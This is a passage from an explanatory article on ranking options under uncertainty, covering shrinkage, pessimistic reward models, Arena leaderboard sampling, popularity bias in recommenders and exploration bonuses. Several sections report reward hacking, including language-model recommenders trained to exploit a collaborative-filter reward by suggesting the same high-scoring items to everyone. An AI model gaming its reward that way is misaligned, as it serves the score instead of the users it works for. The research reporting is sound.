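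A rough calculation suggests that luck alone could produce a gain of that size. On Arena's scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning, and a rating based on 3,000 evenly matched votes has a standard error of about 6 points. If a developer tested 50 equally good versions, the highest rating would be about 14 points too high on average. If the versions differed in quality, the developer would gain more, but some of that gain would be real, because testing would help it find its best model.

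The amount of evidence also differed between developers. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest daily share for a model from Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Arena said it showed the best models more often to improve users' experience. A model with a tenth of the votes has a confidence interval about three times as wide. If a leaderboard with such unequal sampling ranked models by the bottom of the interval, as TTS Arena does, it would rank some models lower because it had chosen to show them less often.

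Arena has since changed several practices. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 it began giving less weight to common kinds of comparison. This balances the influence of different models but can't supply missing votes, and the confidence intervals became wider. In September 2025 Arena began marking a score as preliminary if the developer had tested the model anonymously before release, until enough new votes come in. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although the official list had only 47.

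Arena has not adopted the proposals to publish every private result and to cap the number of private models, for example at three at a time. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets developers test multiple versions of a model, subject to the site's capacity, and withdraw unreleased ones. It also allows extra sampling of new and leading models. A version of the policy that also covers AI agents, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the private testing rules but no longer mentions extra sampling.

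Collecting new votes works better than lowering every uncertain score, because the luck that helped a model win its private test doesn't carry over to new votes. If Arena pools old and new votes, another 3,000 votes would cut an 11-point overestimate to about 5.5 points. But this only works if someone can test the winner again before relying on it.

### When shrinkage is enough, and when it isn't

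*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post about Smith and Winkler's paper, explains that their own remedy was to rank options by their posterior means. If the prior is right, these scores are unbiased given the evidence. The evaluator bases its choice on that same evidence, so the winner will on average be as good as its score, however many options there were.

In the example where true quality has a standard deviation of 0.3, shrinkage lowers the top thinly supported estimate from 0.90 to 0.24 on average, and the top well-documented one from 0.49 to 0.44. The lowered estimates equal the options' average true qualities, so shrinkage has removed the optimizer's curse. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty as well could only make the evaluator's choices worse on average.

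Ben-Haim objects that people often don't know where to get the prior. Suppose the evaluator believes that true qualities have a standard deviation of 0.6, twice the real figure, and so shrinks its estimates too little. The top thinly supported option then gets an average score of 0.53 and the top well-documented one 0.47, so the evaluator will often choose the worse option. In this example, subtracting one posterior standard deviation from each score makes up for the mistaken prior by changing the averages to 0.15 and 0.37, which puts the well-documented option ahead.

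The evaluator could estimate the prior from the data, but a small dataset may not be enough. A commenter on the forum post gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One is labelled 50, which is exact. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest is 60. Applying the method that Efron and Morris used for baseball players to those nine labels lowers the 60 to about 52, which is still higher than 50. Each of the nine boxes actually held 45 coins. Subtracting one posterior standard deviation, about 4.5 coins, would have lowered the score to 47.5 and led to the right choice. The commenter deliberately made the uncertain boxes worse, so the example shows how an estimated prior can fail but not how often it does.

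Pessimists also worry that training can amplify a reward model's errors. A shop ranks products that already exist, but a language model in training produces new responses and shifts toward whatever scores well. If the reward model overrates some strange kind of response, training can make that kind common, a failure known as reward hacking. A prior based on ordinary responses may be accurate for them and still be badly wrong about the strange ones.

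### What a lower confidence bound guarantees

Ranking by the lower confidence bound, which is an estimate minus a multiple of its uncertainty, gives a guarantee without any prior. Suppose each option has an estimate x and an interval that extends a distance w on either side, and every true quality θ lies inside its interval. The evaluator selects the option with the highest value of x − w. Writing s for the selected option and b for the best one again,

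θ(s) ≥ x(s) − w(s) ≥ x(b) − w(b) ≥ θ(b) − 2w(b)

The selected option s is at least as good as its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the lower bound of the best option b. The estimate x(b) is at most w(b) below b's true quality, and b's lower bound is w(b) below x(b). So choosing s instead of b loses at most 2w(b), the full width of b's interval.

The guarantee does not depend on how uncertain the other options are. Compare an evaluator that simply picks the highest estimate. The same kind of argument gives a maximum loss of w(b) + w(s), which includes the uncertainty of the selected option. Since selection favours options with large errors, w(s) will often be large. Under the pessimistic rule, a thousand poorly tested options can't do much harm as long as the best option is well tested and all the intervals hold. (With more options, each interval has to be somewhat wider for all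 of them to hold at once.)

If the best option is thinly supported, the guarantee is very weak. For all 20 intervals in the earlier example to hold with at least 95% probability, each must extend about three error standard deviations either way. The maximum loss is then about 0.6 if the best option is well documented and about 3.0 if it is thinly supported. A loss of 3.0 is ten times the standard deviation of true quality, so almost any choice would satisfy the guarantee. For a phone accessory with a single review, a 95% interval extends about 2.6 stars either way. If that accessory is the best one, the guarantee allows a loss of 5.1 stars, although the largest possible loss on the scale is four.

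Evaluators can also combine the two approaches by shrinking each score first and then subtracting a penalty. Here are the four phone accessories from the previous section, with a penalty of one posterior standard deviation:

| Option | Average rating | Reviews | Posterior mean | Posterior SD | Mean minus one SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 150 | 4.58 | 0.11 | 4.47 |
| B | 4.9 | 6 | 4.48 | 0.43 | 4.05 |
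| C | 3.1 | 154 | 3.11 | 0.10 | 3.01 |
| D | 3.1 | 29 | 3.17 | 0.23 | 2.94 |

The penalty widens A's lead over B from 0.10 to 0.43 stars. It also puts C above D, reversing the order that shrinkage gives, as would any penalty larger than about 0.42 standard deviations. Under the model, D still has a 58% chance of being the better product, so a shopper who picks C gets a slightly worse product on average than one who picks D.

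That shopper does get more safety, since D has about a 5.6% chance of deserving less than 2.8 stars, compared with 0.1% for C. The value of that safety depends on what the shopper needs. Ben-Haim suggests that someone with a minimum requirement choose the option whose estimate could be most wrong, relative to its typical error, without the option falling below that minimum. Applied to the raw averages of A and B, this rule favours A for any requirement below about 4.5 stars. Above that it favours B, because A has almost no room for error or already falls short. So focusing on the worst case doesn't always favour the well-documented option.

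### Pessimistic reward models

For a reward model, the usual way to penalise uncertainty is to replace the score r(x, y) with

r(x, y) − β·u(x, y)

Here u is an estimate of the uncertainty about response y to prompt x, such as the disagreement among several reward models, and β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose one response scores 3.0 with an uncertainty of 0.2 and another scores 3.6 with an uncertainty of 1.0. The second response wins by 3.1 to 2.9 if β is 0.5, but the first wins by 2.8 to 2.6 if β is 1. The developer has to decide how cautious to be, and whether u is a good measure of the reward model's errors.

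The theory behind penalising uncertain options comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed dataset and can't try anything new. The system is choosing a policy, which is a rule for selecting actions or responses. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) distinguishes between all-policy coverage, which requires data on everything that any candidate policy might do, and single-policy coverage, which requires data only on what one good policy would do. One way to measure coverage is to divide the probability of each action under the policy by its probability in the data, and take the largest ratio. If a good policy would give a certain kind of answer 40% of the time and only 2% of the data are answers of that kind, the ratio for that kind of answer is 20. If the data contain no such answers, the ratio is infinite.

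Pessimism makes single-policy coverage sufficient for the same reason that the lower-bound guarantee depends only on w(b). A developer who picks the policy with the highest estimated reward needs good data on whichever policy that turns out to be. Penalising uncertainty rules out poorly covered policies, so a pessimistic developer needs good data on only one policy that performs well. If the best policy is poorly covered, the developer can expect to do about as well as the best well-covered policy.

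Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao proved in 2023 that penalising uncertainty can help when a reward model is trained on comparisons. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Under these assumptions, choosing the response with the highest fitted reward can fail no matter how many comparisons there are. A pessimistic method instead judges each policy by the worst reward function that is still consistent with the data. If the data cover the best policy, this method's loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

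More data can fail to help. If an unusual kind of response appears in just one comparison and happens to win, fitting the comparisons as closely as possible will push its score as high as the model allows. A million more comparisons between other responses will not correct that score, but a penalty for uncertainty can stop the developer from acting on it.

Audrey Huang and colleagues applied pessimism in 2025 to best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. They proved that the result can get worse as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a badly overrated response. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, picks a response at random, using weights of

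max(0, r(y) − λ) / β

where λ is set so that the weights average 1 across the sample. Suppose 8,191 responses score 3 and one freak response scores 10. Ordinary best-of-N is certain to pick the freak. With β at 1, λ comes to about 2, so the freak gets a weight of 8 and has about a 0.1% chance of selection. This method doesn't need a separate estimate of uncertainty, because it limits how far any response's chance can rise above its frequency in the language model's own output. The drawback is that a response that really deserves a 10 will be almost as unlikely to be picked.

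Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the pessimism into the reward model itself. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model. It then repeatedly samples responses, finds the ones that the current reward model scores highest, and adjusts the model to lower their scores relative to those of reference responses. The training objective is to minimise

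(average score of the selected responses − average score of the reference responses) + β × (error in predicting the recorded comparisons)

The second term discourages lowering high scores that the comparisons support, because doing so would make the predictions worse. Lowering scores with little support harms the predictions less. A larger β means less pessimism in this formula but more in r − βu.

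Xu and colleagues tested PET with a one-billion-parameter language model that summarised Reddit posts. Another AI model judged whether its summaries were better than human ones. The summary picked from 64 samples beat the human one 32.0% of the time with the ordinary reward model and 39.2% with PET. PET also did better with 16, 32 and 128 samples. But the ordinary model's win rate rose from 28.4% with 16 samples to 34.2% with 128, so there was no sign in this range that choosing from more samples made its picks worse.

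The difference was much larger when the language model was trained with reinforcement learning. Developers normally add a penalty for moving far from the original model's outputs, measured by KL divergence. Without this penalty, training on the ordinary reward model gave a win rate of 7.2%, compared with 40.8% for PET. The PET-trained model still wrote good summaries despite moving a long way from the original, with a KL divergence of 114. This is evidence that a pessimistic reward model can prevent reward hacking without ruling out all unfamiliar outputs.

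This result is weaker evidence that PET improves on usual practice, because the ordinary reward model with the KL penalty reached 40.2%. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred PET's summaries to those of every other method tested, but the win rates ranged from 72.0% down to 50.1%, which is almost a tie. Combining the two forms of pessimism, PET and the KL penalty, lowered the win rate to 36.0%, below that of either alone. PET had a clearer advantage at completing film reviews in a positive tone, where it scored 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for the usual method and 95.0% for the best alternative. Xu and colleagues left InferenceTimePessimism out of the comparison because its win rate was low with the 64 samples per prompt they could manage, far fewer than the 8,192 its developers had used.

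Given enough comparisons, PET provably does nearly as well as any best-of-N policy that the data cover, but the number required could be enormous. If rewards range from −3 to 3, and the theorem's coverage coefficient and the logarithm that measures the reward model's complexity are both 1, the guaranteed gap doesn't fall below half a point until there are more than a million comparisons. A real language model would be far more complex, so the case for PET rests on its experimental results rather than on the theorem.

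## The case that ranking systems wrongly favour popular options

Shrinkage and pessimism both treat a kettle with six reviews differently from one with 150, whatever the reason for the gap. Many researchers who study recommenders think the reason matters, because the ranking system itself often causes the gap. On a large site, the system largely determines what people come across, so its records reflect what it showed as well as what people liked. A system that treats a short record as a sign of low quality therefore penalises options that it rarely showed in the past.

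### What counts as popularity bias

Popularity bias means recommending or choosing popular options more than their expected quality warrants, though *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) found no single definition. In most papers, the term refers to a property of the recommendations, but in some it refers to skew in the data, where a few items have most of the clicks. Data can be skewed without the recommendations being biased, since the skew may just reflect that most people like the same songs.

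In *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024) call a system biased when its recommendations are more popular than the items the user tends to like. They reject another common usage, under which recommending popular items at a higher rate is biased by definition, because popular items may suit the user better. A system can also err the other way, by giving a fan of chart hits too many obscure songs.

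Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, sort the existing measures into three groups. The simplest measures take the average popularity of the recommended items, such as the number of plays each song has had. Others look at how unevenly a system spreads its recommendations over the catalogue. One of these is the share of the catalogue that appears in at least one person's list. Another is the Gini index, which is 0 when every item gets the same number of recommendations and close to 1 when a few items get nearly all of them. The remaining measures compare the recommendations with the user's own history. Popularity lift, for example, is

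(average popularity of recommended items − average popularity of items in the history) / average popularity of items in the history

Whether a ranking system appears to favour popular options can depend on the measure used. A service that gave everyone the same 20 obscure songs would do well on average popularity and terribly on spread. Even two measures of the popularity gap between recommendations and a user's history can disagree. Suppose a listener has played one song with 10 plays across the service and another with 1,000, for an average of 505. Two recommendations with 505 plays each would have a popularity lift of zero. On a logarithmic scale, they would be about five times too popular, and the ideal would be songs with 100 plays, which would be 80% too obscure as measured by popularity lift.

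Lichtenberg and colleagues favour a transformed scale because play counts are so skewed that a few hits can dominate an ordinary average, however much data there is. Schirmer and colleagues object to both kinds of average, because a listener who seems to enjoy both hits and obscure songs might not want two songs of middling popularity. Their measure compares the whole spread of popularity in the recommendations with the spread in the listener's history.

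None of these measures tests whether the neglected items were good. A user's history is also a questionable standard, because earlier recommendations helped to shape it. A listener who has only heard hits will appear to prefer them. Showing that a system wrongly favours popular options also requires evidence about quality, and whether popularity is itself such evidence is a separate question.

The harm is clearest for the people who make the neglected items. Schirmer and colleagues point out that streaming services usually pay musicians by how often people play their work, so a musician whom the service rarely recommends loses income as well as listeners.

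### The exposure loop

Suppose a streaming service has two new songs, and 10% of the listeners who see either one will click on it. The service shows each song to 100 listeners. By luck, song A gets 12 clicks and song B gets eight. The service trains its recommender on these clicks, and the recommender gives A the only available slot. Another 1,000 listeners see A, about 100 of them click, and the service retrains on about 112 clicks for A and eight for B.

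Dividing clicks by showings would still leave B ranked below A. A's click rate would now be about 10.2%, close to its true rate, because new listeners have diluted its early good luck. B's would still be 8% because nobody sees the song any more. Its bad luck would also have been diluted if the system had kept showing it.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, put the loop into a formula. Suppose the log holds D ratings, and the recommended items are on average more popular than the items in the log by an amount θ. If users then add K choices from the recommendations, the average popularity of the log rises by

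K·θ / (D + K)

The next recommender learns from this log, which now leans more towards popular items, so its recommendations do too. With a million old ratings and 6,000 new ones per round, each round adds only about 0.6% of θ. The shift would be much faster on a service that trained only on recent data. The formula also assumes that θ is positive in every round, meaning that the recommender already favours popular items. It describes how such a preference grows, but doesn't prove that every recommender has one.

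Mansoury and colleagues simulated 20 rounds of recommendations using a million film ratings from 6,040 users. The average popularity of the recommended films rose with all three algorithms they tried. But the simulated viewers picked films only from the recommended lists, so they had no other way to find a film that had dropped off the lists.

A more realistic simulation lets shoppers ignore the recommender. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) started from the real Amazon purchases of 2,191 people in 1,561 product categories, then simulated 24 months of shopping. For each purchase, a shopper followed the recommender with a fixed probability and otherwise chose from a mixture of popular categories, old favourites and unfamiliar ones. At the end of each month, the researchers retrained the recommender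 on the most recent purchases, including the simulated ones.

The damage was greatest with LightGCN, an algorithm that learns from the network of links between users and items. When shoppers always followed it, it recommended only the 20 most popular categories. The diversity of purchases across all shoppers was 28% lower than among shoppers who ignored the recommender, and the average overlap between two shoppers' purchases was 110% higher. Yet each shopper's purchases became more evenly spread, by about 11% on the Gini index. A shopper could therefore feel that the recommender was broadening their choices while it steered everyone toward the same things.

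When shoppers always followed NeuMF, a neural network that was the most accurate of the seven recommenders tested, overall diversity was about the same as without a recommender, and the overlap between shoppers fell by 33%. Retraining a recommender on its own output therefore doesn't have to concentrate demand. But even NeuMF brought few new customers to niche categories, whose sales rose mainly because existing customers bought more.

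These shoppers followed the recommender whether or not they would have liked what it suggested. The simulation can show that purchases become concentrated, but it can't show that the neglected categories deserved more sales. Some evidence from real customers also suggests that recommendations concentrate purchases. Barlacchi and colleagues cite experiments on a retail site, published by Lee and Hosanagar in 2018, in which recommendations made each customer's purchases more diverse but made all customers' purchases combined less diverse. Other field studies that Barlacchi and colleagues review found that recommendations narrowed individual choices as well.

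*Agentic Feedback Loop Modeling Improves Recommendation and User Simulation* (2024) seems to contradict the loop. It had one AI agent make recommendations to another that played the user, and found that the exchange reduced popularity bias. Barlacchi and colleagues note that this set-up never retrains the recommender. The loop depends on retraining with data from users' past choices, so both findings could be right.

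### Ratings that are missing for a reason

In the cases so far, missing evidence has counted against obscure options. Missing ratings can instead favour them, because people tend to watch and rate what they expect to like.

Suppose 100 people could rate a niche film. Twenty are fans of the genre and would give it five stars, and the other 80 would give it two. The true average is (20 × 5 + 80 × 2)/100, or 2.6. Each fan has a 50% chance of rating the film, and everyone else has a 5% chance. On average, the film gets ten five-star ratings and four two-star ratings, which have a mean of 58/14, or 4.14.

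The film has few ratings, and they make it look much better than it is. Shrinking its score toward the prior for phone accessories would only lower it from 4.14 to about 4.06. If more people rated the film in the same proportions, the shrunken score would rise back toward 4.14, and a confidence interval would narrow around the same wrong number. Both methods assume that the people who rated the film are a fair sample of everyone who might rate it.

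Statisticians say that such ratings are missing not at random. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, borrowed a remedy from medical studies in which the patients who got a drug differ from those who didn't. It uses the propensity, which is the probability that a given rating was observed at all. Inverse propensity weighting divides each observed rating by its propensity:

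estimated average = (1/N) × the sum, over observed ratings, of rating / propensity

N is the number of people, including those who gave no rating. Each fan's rating has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, so the ten fans' ratings count as 20. Each rating from anyone else has a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, so the four other ratings count as 80. The estimate is (10 × 5 × 2 + 4 × 2 × 20)/100 = 2.6, which is the true average. This works in general because a rating that appears with probability p and has a weight of 1/p counts once on average.

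However, the estimate depends heavily on those four ratings, each of which adds 0.4 stars. If only two of the 80 rated the film, the estimate would fall to 1.8, and if six did, it would rise to 3.4. Its standard deviation is about 0.8 stars. That is still better than being 1.5 stars too high every time, but it makes the estimate a poor basis for ranking two films that differ by half a star.

A common fix is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N. The estimate is then 3.0 with two such ratings and 2.4 with six, so it varies much less. Schnabel and colleagues note that this version is slightly biased but has lower variance.

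Neither version can recover opinions that had no chance of being recorded. If the 80 never see the film, their propensity is zero, and no weight can make up for their missing opinions. The method also requires the propensities. A service that picks what to show at random, with probabilities it has chosen, can look them up, but when people choose for themselves, someone has to estimate them.

Schnabel and colleagues describe two ways of doing this. One predicts who will rate what from information about the people and the items. The other uses a small survey in which people rate items chosen at random, and applies Bayes' rule:

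P(observed | rating) = P(rating | observed) × P(observed) / P(rating)

In the film example, 14 of the 100 people rated the film, and 10 of those 14 ratings are fives. A survey would find that 20% of people would give it a five. The propensity for fives is therefore (10/14 × 14/100)/0.2, or 0.5.

A wrong propensity brings back some of the bias. If the site used 10% instead of the true 5% as the chance that a non-fan rates the film, the estimate would average 1.8. But in the researchers' simulations, even poor propensity estimates never did worse than treating the observed ratings as a fair sample.

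Those simulations also show that the usual accuracy tests can be badly misleading. Schnabel and colleagues built a complete table of film ratings and revealed 5% of it, with high ratings more likely to appear. They then compared two sets of predictions. The first wrongly gave five stars to many films that deserved one, and the second wrongly gave five stars to the same number of films that deserved four. The true average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. When measured on the revealed ratings alone, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the less accurate set appeared more accurate. Propensity weighting gave the correct figures on average.

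To test the method on real people's ratings, the researchers trained a standard recommendation model with and without the weights. They trained it on ratings that people had chosen to give and tested it on ratings of randomly selected items. On Yahoo's music data, with more than 300,000 chosen ratings, the weights reduced the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989. In a mock coat shop with 290 participants, they reduced it from 1.202 to 1.093. The Yahoo propensities came from a random sample of ratings that the unweighted model didn't use, so part of the larger gain may reflect that extra information. Random ratings are expensive to collect, and *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes later methods that use small samples of them to correct estimated propensities.

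Correcting for exposure can therefore lower an obscure option's rank as well as raise it. A ranking by clicks would probably place the niche film too low because few people saw it, while a ranking by average rating would place it too high because those who saw it were mostly fans. A score of 2.6 is right only for a list that everyone sees. A recommender that can recognise the fans should predict five stars for them and show them the film.

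### How new items inherit the bias

Meehan and Pauwels (2025), in *On Inherited Popularity Bias in Cold-Start Item Recommendation*, found that the popularity of older items can help or hurt a new item even before it has any clicks.

Recommenders often handle new items with a second model, which uses an item's text and images to predict how the main recommender would represent it. Meehan and Pauwels tested three such models on datasets of Amazon clothing, Amazon electronics and short videos. In each dataset, they set aside 20% of the items as new and trained the main recommender on the other 80%. They then trained each of the three models to imitate the main recommender and generated recommendations from the new items.

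A model called GoRec filled 27.6% of all the places in users' top 20 with just 50 of the 12,601 new electronics items. Another 1,326 items did not appear in anybody's top 20. The favoured items tended to look like existing bestsellers, because the model had learned which descriptions and images go with popularity and predicted that similar new items would be popular too. These predictions were often wrong. Some items got tens of thousands of places though only a handful of users wanted them, while new items that really were popular often got few.

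These models represent each user and each item as a vector, or list of numbers, and compute a score by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. An item with a longer vector, meaning one with larger numbers, gets higher scores for many users, even when it only loosely matches their tastes. Popular items tend to develop long vectors in training because they come up often, and new items that resemble them get long vectors too.

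Meehan and Pauwels therefore adjusted the lengths after training:

new length = μ + (old length − μ) / (1 + α)

Here μ is the average length of existing items' vectors and α sets the strength of the correction. With α at 1, every vector's length moves halfway to the average. On electronics, the correction cut the share of places taken by GoRec's top 50 items to 13.6%, and cut the number of items that nobody saw from 1,326 to six.

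Accuracy fell only slightly. On a standard measure that gives more credit for relevant items near the top of the list, the three models' scores fell by 5% to 13% on electronics and barely changed on clothing and videos. An item counted as relevant if the user had a recorded interaction with it, which again depends partly on what users had seen. On electronics, all three models did worse in the top 20 than a simple rule that recommends new items similar to those the user has already chosen, although GoRec beat the rule when the list was extended to 50. So at least some of the models' preference for likely hits was an error, unlike the usual case, where popular items are safe guesses.

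### Recommenders built on language models

A language model can recommend films or books without click data because its training data includes text about them. It might therefore avoid the exposure loop, in which popular items are shown more often and so get more clicks. Or it might simply favour items that are famous across the internet instead of those popular on one site.

Lichtenberg and colleagues expected that a language model might favour popular films, but their simple film recommender had less popularity bias than traditional systems, even without instructions to avoid hits. In *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2026) reached a similar but more qualified result with two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave each model a list of items that a user liked, asked for 50 recommendations and analysed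 the first ten. The table shows the average number of recorded interactions per recommended item. Collaborative filtering uses patterns in what users chose, and content-based filtering uses features such as genre.

| Recommender | Books | Music | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.7 | 31.7 | 22.2 |
| Most accurate content-based filter | 7.2 | 134.6 | 127.1 |
| GPT-4 | 40.0 | 102.1 | 95.7 |
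| Most accurate collaborative filter | 44.1 | 153.1 | 100.4 |
| Most popular items for everyone | 138.4 | 348.3 | 182.5 |

GPT-4 recommended less popular items than the best collaborative filter in all three domains (films, books and music), though the difference was small for films. It was about twice as accurate as any traditional method on books, but much less accurate than the best traditional method on films. For film users with ten or fewer recorded interactions, GPT-4 recommended more popular films than the collaborative filter did, with an average of 102.9 interactions per film compared with 65.1. GPT-4 chose better-known films when it had less information about the user, but this did not happen with books or music.

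These figures may not apply to items the model has never read about. Di Palma and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 had memorised about 81% of a closely related film dataset. The table also measures popularity by interactions within each dataset, so an item that is famous in books and articles but has few interactions there would count as obscure. A bias toward fame could therefore go unnoticed.

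Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs*, found that asking a language model for less obvious films was not enough to correct its bias towards popular ones. They counted the top 20% of films by number of interactions as popular. When they asked for a diverse list, the model mostly recommended popular films from different genres, and its accuracy fell. Asking it explicitly not to recommend only popular films helped somewhat, but it still recommended too few niche films to people who mainly watched them. Luo and colleagues conclude that language models inherit popularity bias and even amplify it. They got better results by telling the model which items were popular and how much each user favoured popular ones.

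The disagreement is partly about the standard of comparison. A model can favour popular films less than a traditional recommender does and still favour them more than a niche viewer would like. The bias also depends on how developers use the language model. *EchoTrace* (2026) tested two systems in which a language model generates extra data for a conventional recommender, and both increased popularity bias on all three datasets. A third system, in which the language model made the recommendations itself, left the bias unchanged or reduced it slightly. But its hallucination rate was 4% to 13%, and invented items can make a list look more varied than it is.

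Training a language model on click data may also undo its advantage. *LBR* (2026), a paper mainly about a bias related to the length of items' names, cites earlier findings that language models can favour popular items even more strongly after such fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning may have a similar effect. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (November 2026) examined language models trained to maximise the score of a collaborative filter, which acts as a reward model. The models exploited the part of the score that is the same for every user, which is an item's average score across all user histories. This average is associated with popularity, though the paper warns against equating them. If a film averages four points across all users, a model can collect about four points per recommendation by suggesting it to everybody, without learning what each person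 likes.

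## The case for giving little-tested options a bonus

Correcting for popularity makes better use of old records, but no weighting can reveal what people would think of an option nobody has seen, so someone has to try it. Many researchers want ranking systems to place little-tested options higher than their expected quality alone would justify, which they call exploration. The argument depends on choices being repeated. Trying an option that is probably worse will probably give a worse result today, but what the system learns can improve every later choice.

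### What a trial is worth

Phone accessories A and B from the earlier example have posterior means of 4.58 and 4.48 stars, but B still has a 41% chance of being the better product. A shop that always recommends the product with the higher posterior mean will recommend A, so B gets no new reviews and the shop never finds out whether B is better.

Suppose the shop instead recommends B to the next ten buyers, and all ten review it. Each buyer gives up 0.10 stars on average, or about one star in total. There is a 37% chance that the new reviews will lift B's posterior mean above A's, in which case the shop switches to B. Otherwise it goes back to A. The average gain for each later buyer is

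s·φ(d/s) − d·Φ(−d/s)

where d is A's current lead (0.10), s is the standard deviation of the likely change in B's posterior mean (0.31), and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The gain comes to about 0.078 stars, so the trial pays for itself after 14 more sales. Over 1,000 sales it would bring in about 78 stars for a cost of one.

Real trials are less worthwhile because the five-star limit reduces B's upside and most buyers don't leave reviews. If one in 20 does, the shop needs 200 sales to collect ten reviews, and the trial breaks even after about 270 more. Someone who needs just one accessory should buy A, since they have no later purchase for the trial to inform.

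Uncertainty alone does not make an option worth trying. If B's posterior mean were 3.5, with the same uncertainty, ten reviews would almost never change the shop's decision. The trial would then be worthwhile only if more than half a million sales followed it.

### Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling

Calculating the value of every possible trial is impractical with thousands of options, so developers use simpler rules. The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, picks the option with the highest value of

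posterior mean + c × posterior SD, where posterior SD = σ/√(n + k)

The bonus shrinks as the number of reviews, n, grows. With c = 1, A scores 4.58 + 0.11 = 4.69 and B scores 4.48 + 0.43 = 4.91, so the shop recommends B, as it would for any c above about 0.32.

If B's next ten reviews average 4.3, its posterior mean falls to 4.39 and its score to 4.68, which puts A back in first place. If they average 4.7, B's posterior mean rises to 4.59, and B leads even without a bonus. An option that this rule overrates gets tried, which reveals the mistake, but a pessimistic rule can keep underrating an option because the option gets no more trials. Many versions of UCB also raise c slowly as the total number of choices grows, so that a few unlucky reviews don't rule out an option for good.

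Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, uses chance instead of a fixed bonus. For each buyer, the system draws a random value from each option's posterior distribution and recommends the option with the highest draw. If the draws are 4.55 for A and 4.71 for B, for example, the buyer sees B. Over many buyers, B gets 41% of the recommendations, which is its probability of being better. After ten more reviews averaging 4.3, B's share would fall to 27%, and after 100 such reviews it would fall to 5%.

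Thompson sampling's randomness helps when feedback is slow. UCB would send every buyer to B until the new reviews arrived, while Thompson sampling would split them between the two. *Online Matching* (2023) describes this problem in a UCB system on YouTube. A viewer's reaction typically took 45 minutes to reach the system, so the engineers had it choose at random among the five videos with the highest upper bounds. They then tested the effect of longer delays on total reward, which combined measures of engagement and satisfaction. Adding 20 minutes reduced the total reward from the explored videos by 11.8%, and adding 40 minutes reduced it by 22.8%.

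### An exploration bonus in hiring

Employers face the same choice between safe options and ones they would learn more from. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied 88,666 applications for business and data analysis jobs at a large American company between January 2016 and April 2019. The company interviewed about 5% of applicants and hired about a tenth of those it interviewed.

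The researchers compared the recruiters with two algorithms. A supervised learning model estimated each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed, and selected the applicants with the highest estimates. The UCB model started from the same estimates but added a bonus, equal to 1.96 times a measure of how unusual the applicant was relative to the training data. An uncommon degree or work history could raise the bonus, as could belonging to an ethnic group that the company had seldom interviewed. Both models trained on applications from 2016 and 2017, then selected from 39,947 later ones, updating after every 100 applicants.

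| Who chose the interviewees | Share hired after interview | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Women interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Supervised model | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| UCB model | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

About 13% of all applicants were Black or Hispanic. The supervised model cut their share of interviews by more than half, and the UCB model more than doubled it.

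The 32% and 27% are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues calculated them with inverse propensity weighting, the method Schnabel and colleagues used for films. It works here only if recruiters had no useful information that was missing from the data. This could be checked because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. Strict recruiters' choices did no better in interviews than lenient recruiters' choices, so recruiters don't seem to have been using such information.

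Both algorithms clearly beat the recruiters, but it is less clear that the bonus helped. The supervised model's estimated yield was five points higher than the UCB model's. Among applicants the company actually interviewed, however, the UCB model did better. When each model chose its top quarter, 14.2% of those picked only by the UCB model were hired, compared with 9.9% of those picked only by the supervised model. Li and colleagues treat the two yields as similar, and they saw no evidence that either model learned during the 16 months. One obstacle was that the models could update only on applicants the recruiters had also chosen to interview.

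The evidence that the bonus helps the model learn comes from simulations. In one, the researchers made Black applicants steadily stronger during 2018, until all of them would have been hired. The UCB model detected this improvement much sooner than the supervised model, because the supervised model was selecting hardly any Black applicants for interviews. When the researchers made a minority group weaker, the UCB model selected far fewer of its members. These scenarios are extreme, but they show how a bonus differs from a quota, which would have kept the group's share of interviews fixed. A supervised model with a quota that matched the applicant pool had an estimated yield of only about 10%.

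Removing race, ethnicity and gender from the UCB model's data lowered the Black and Hispanic share from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and slightly reduced yield. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Without data showing that Asian applicants belonged to the largest group, the model rated them as more unusual because of their less common education and work histories. Who benefits from a bonus therefore depends on which features the developer uses to measure novelty.

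### Large experiments on recommenders

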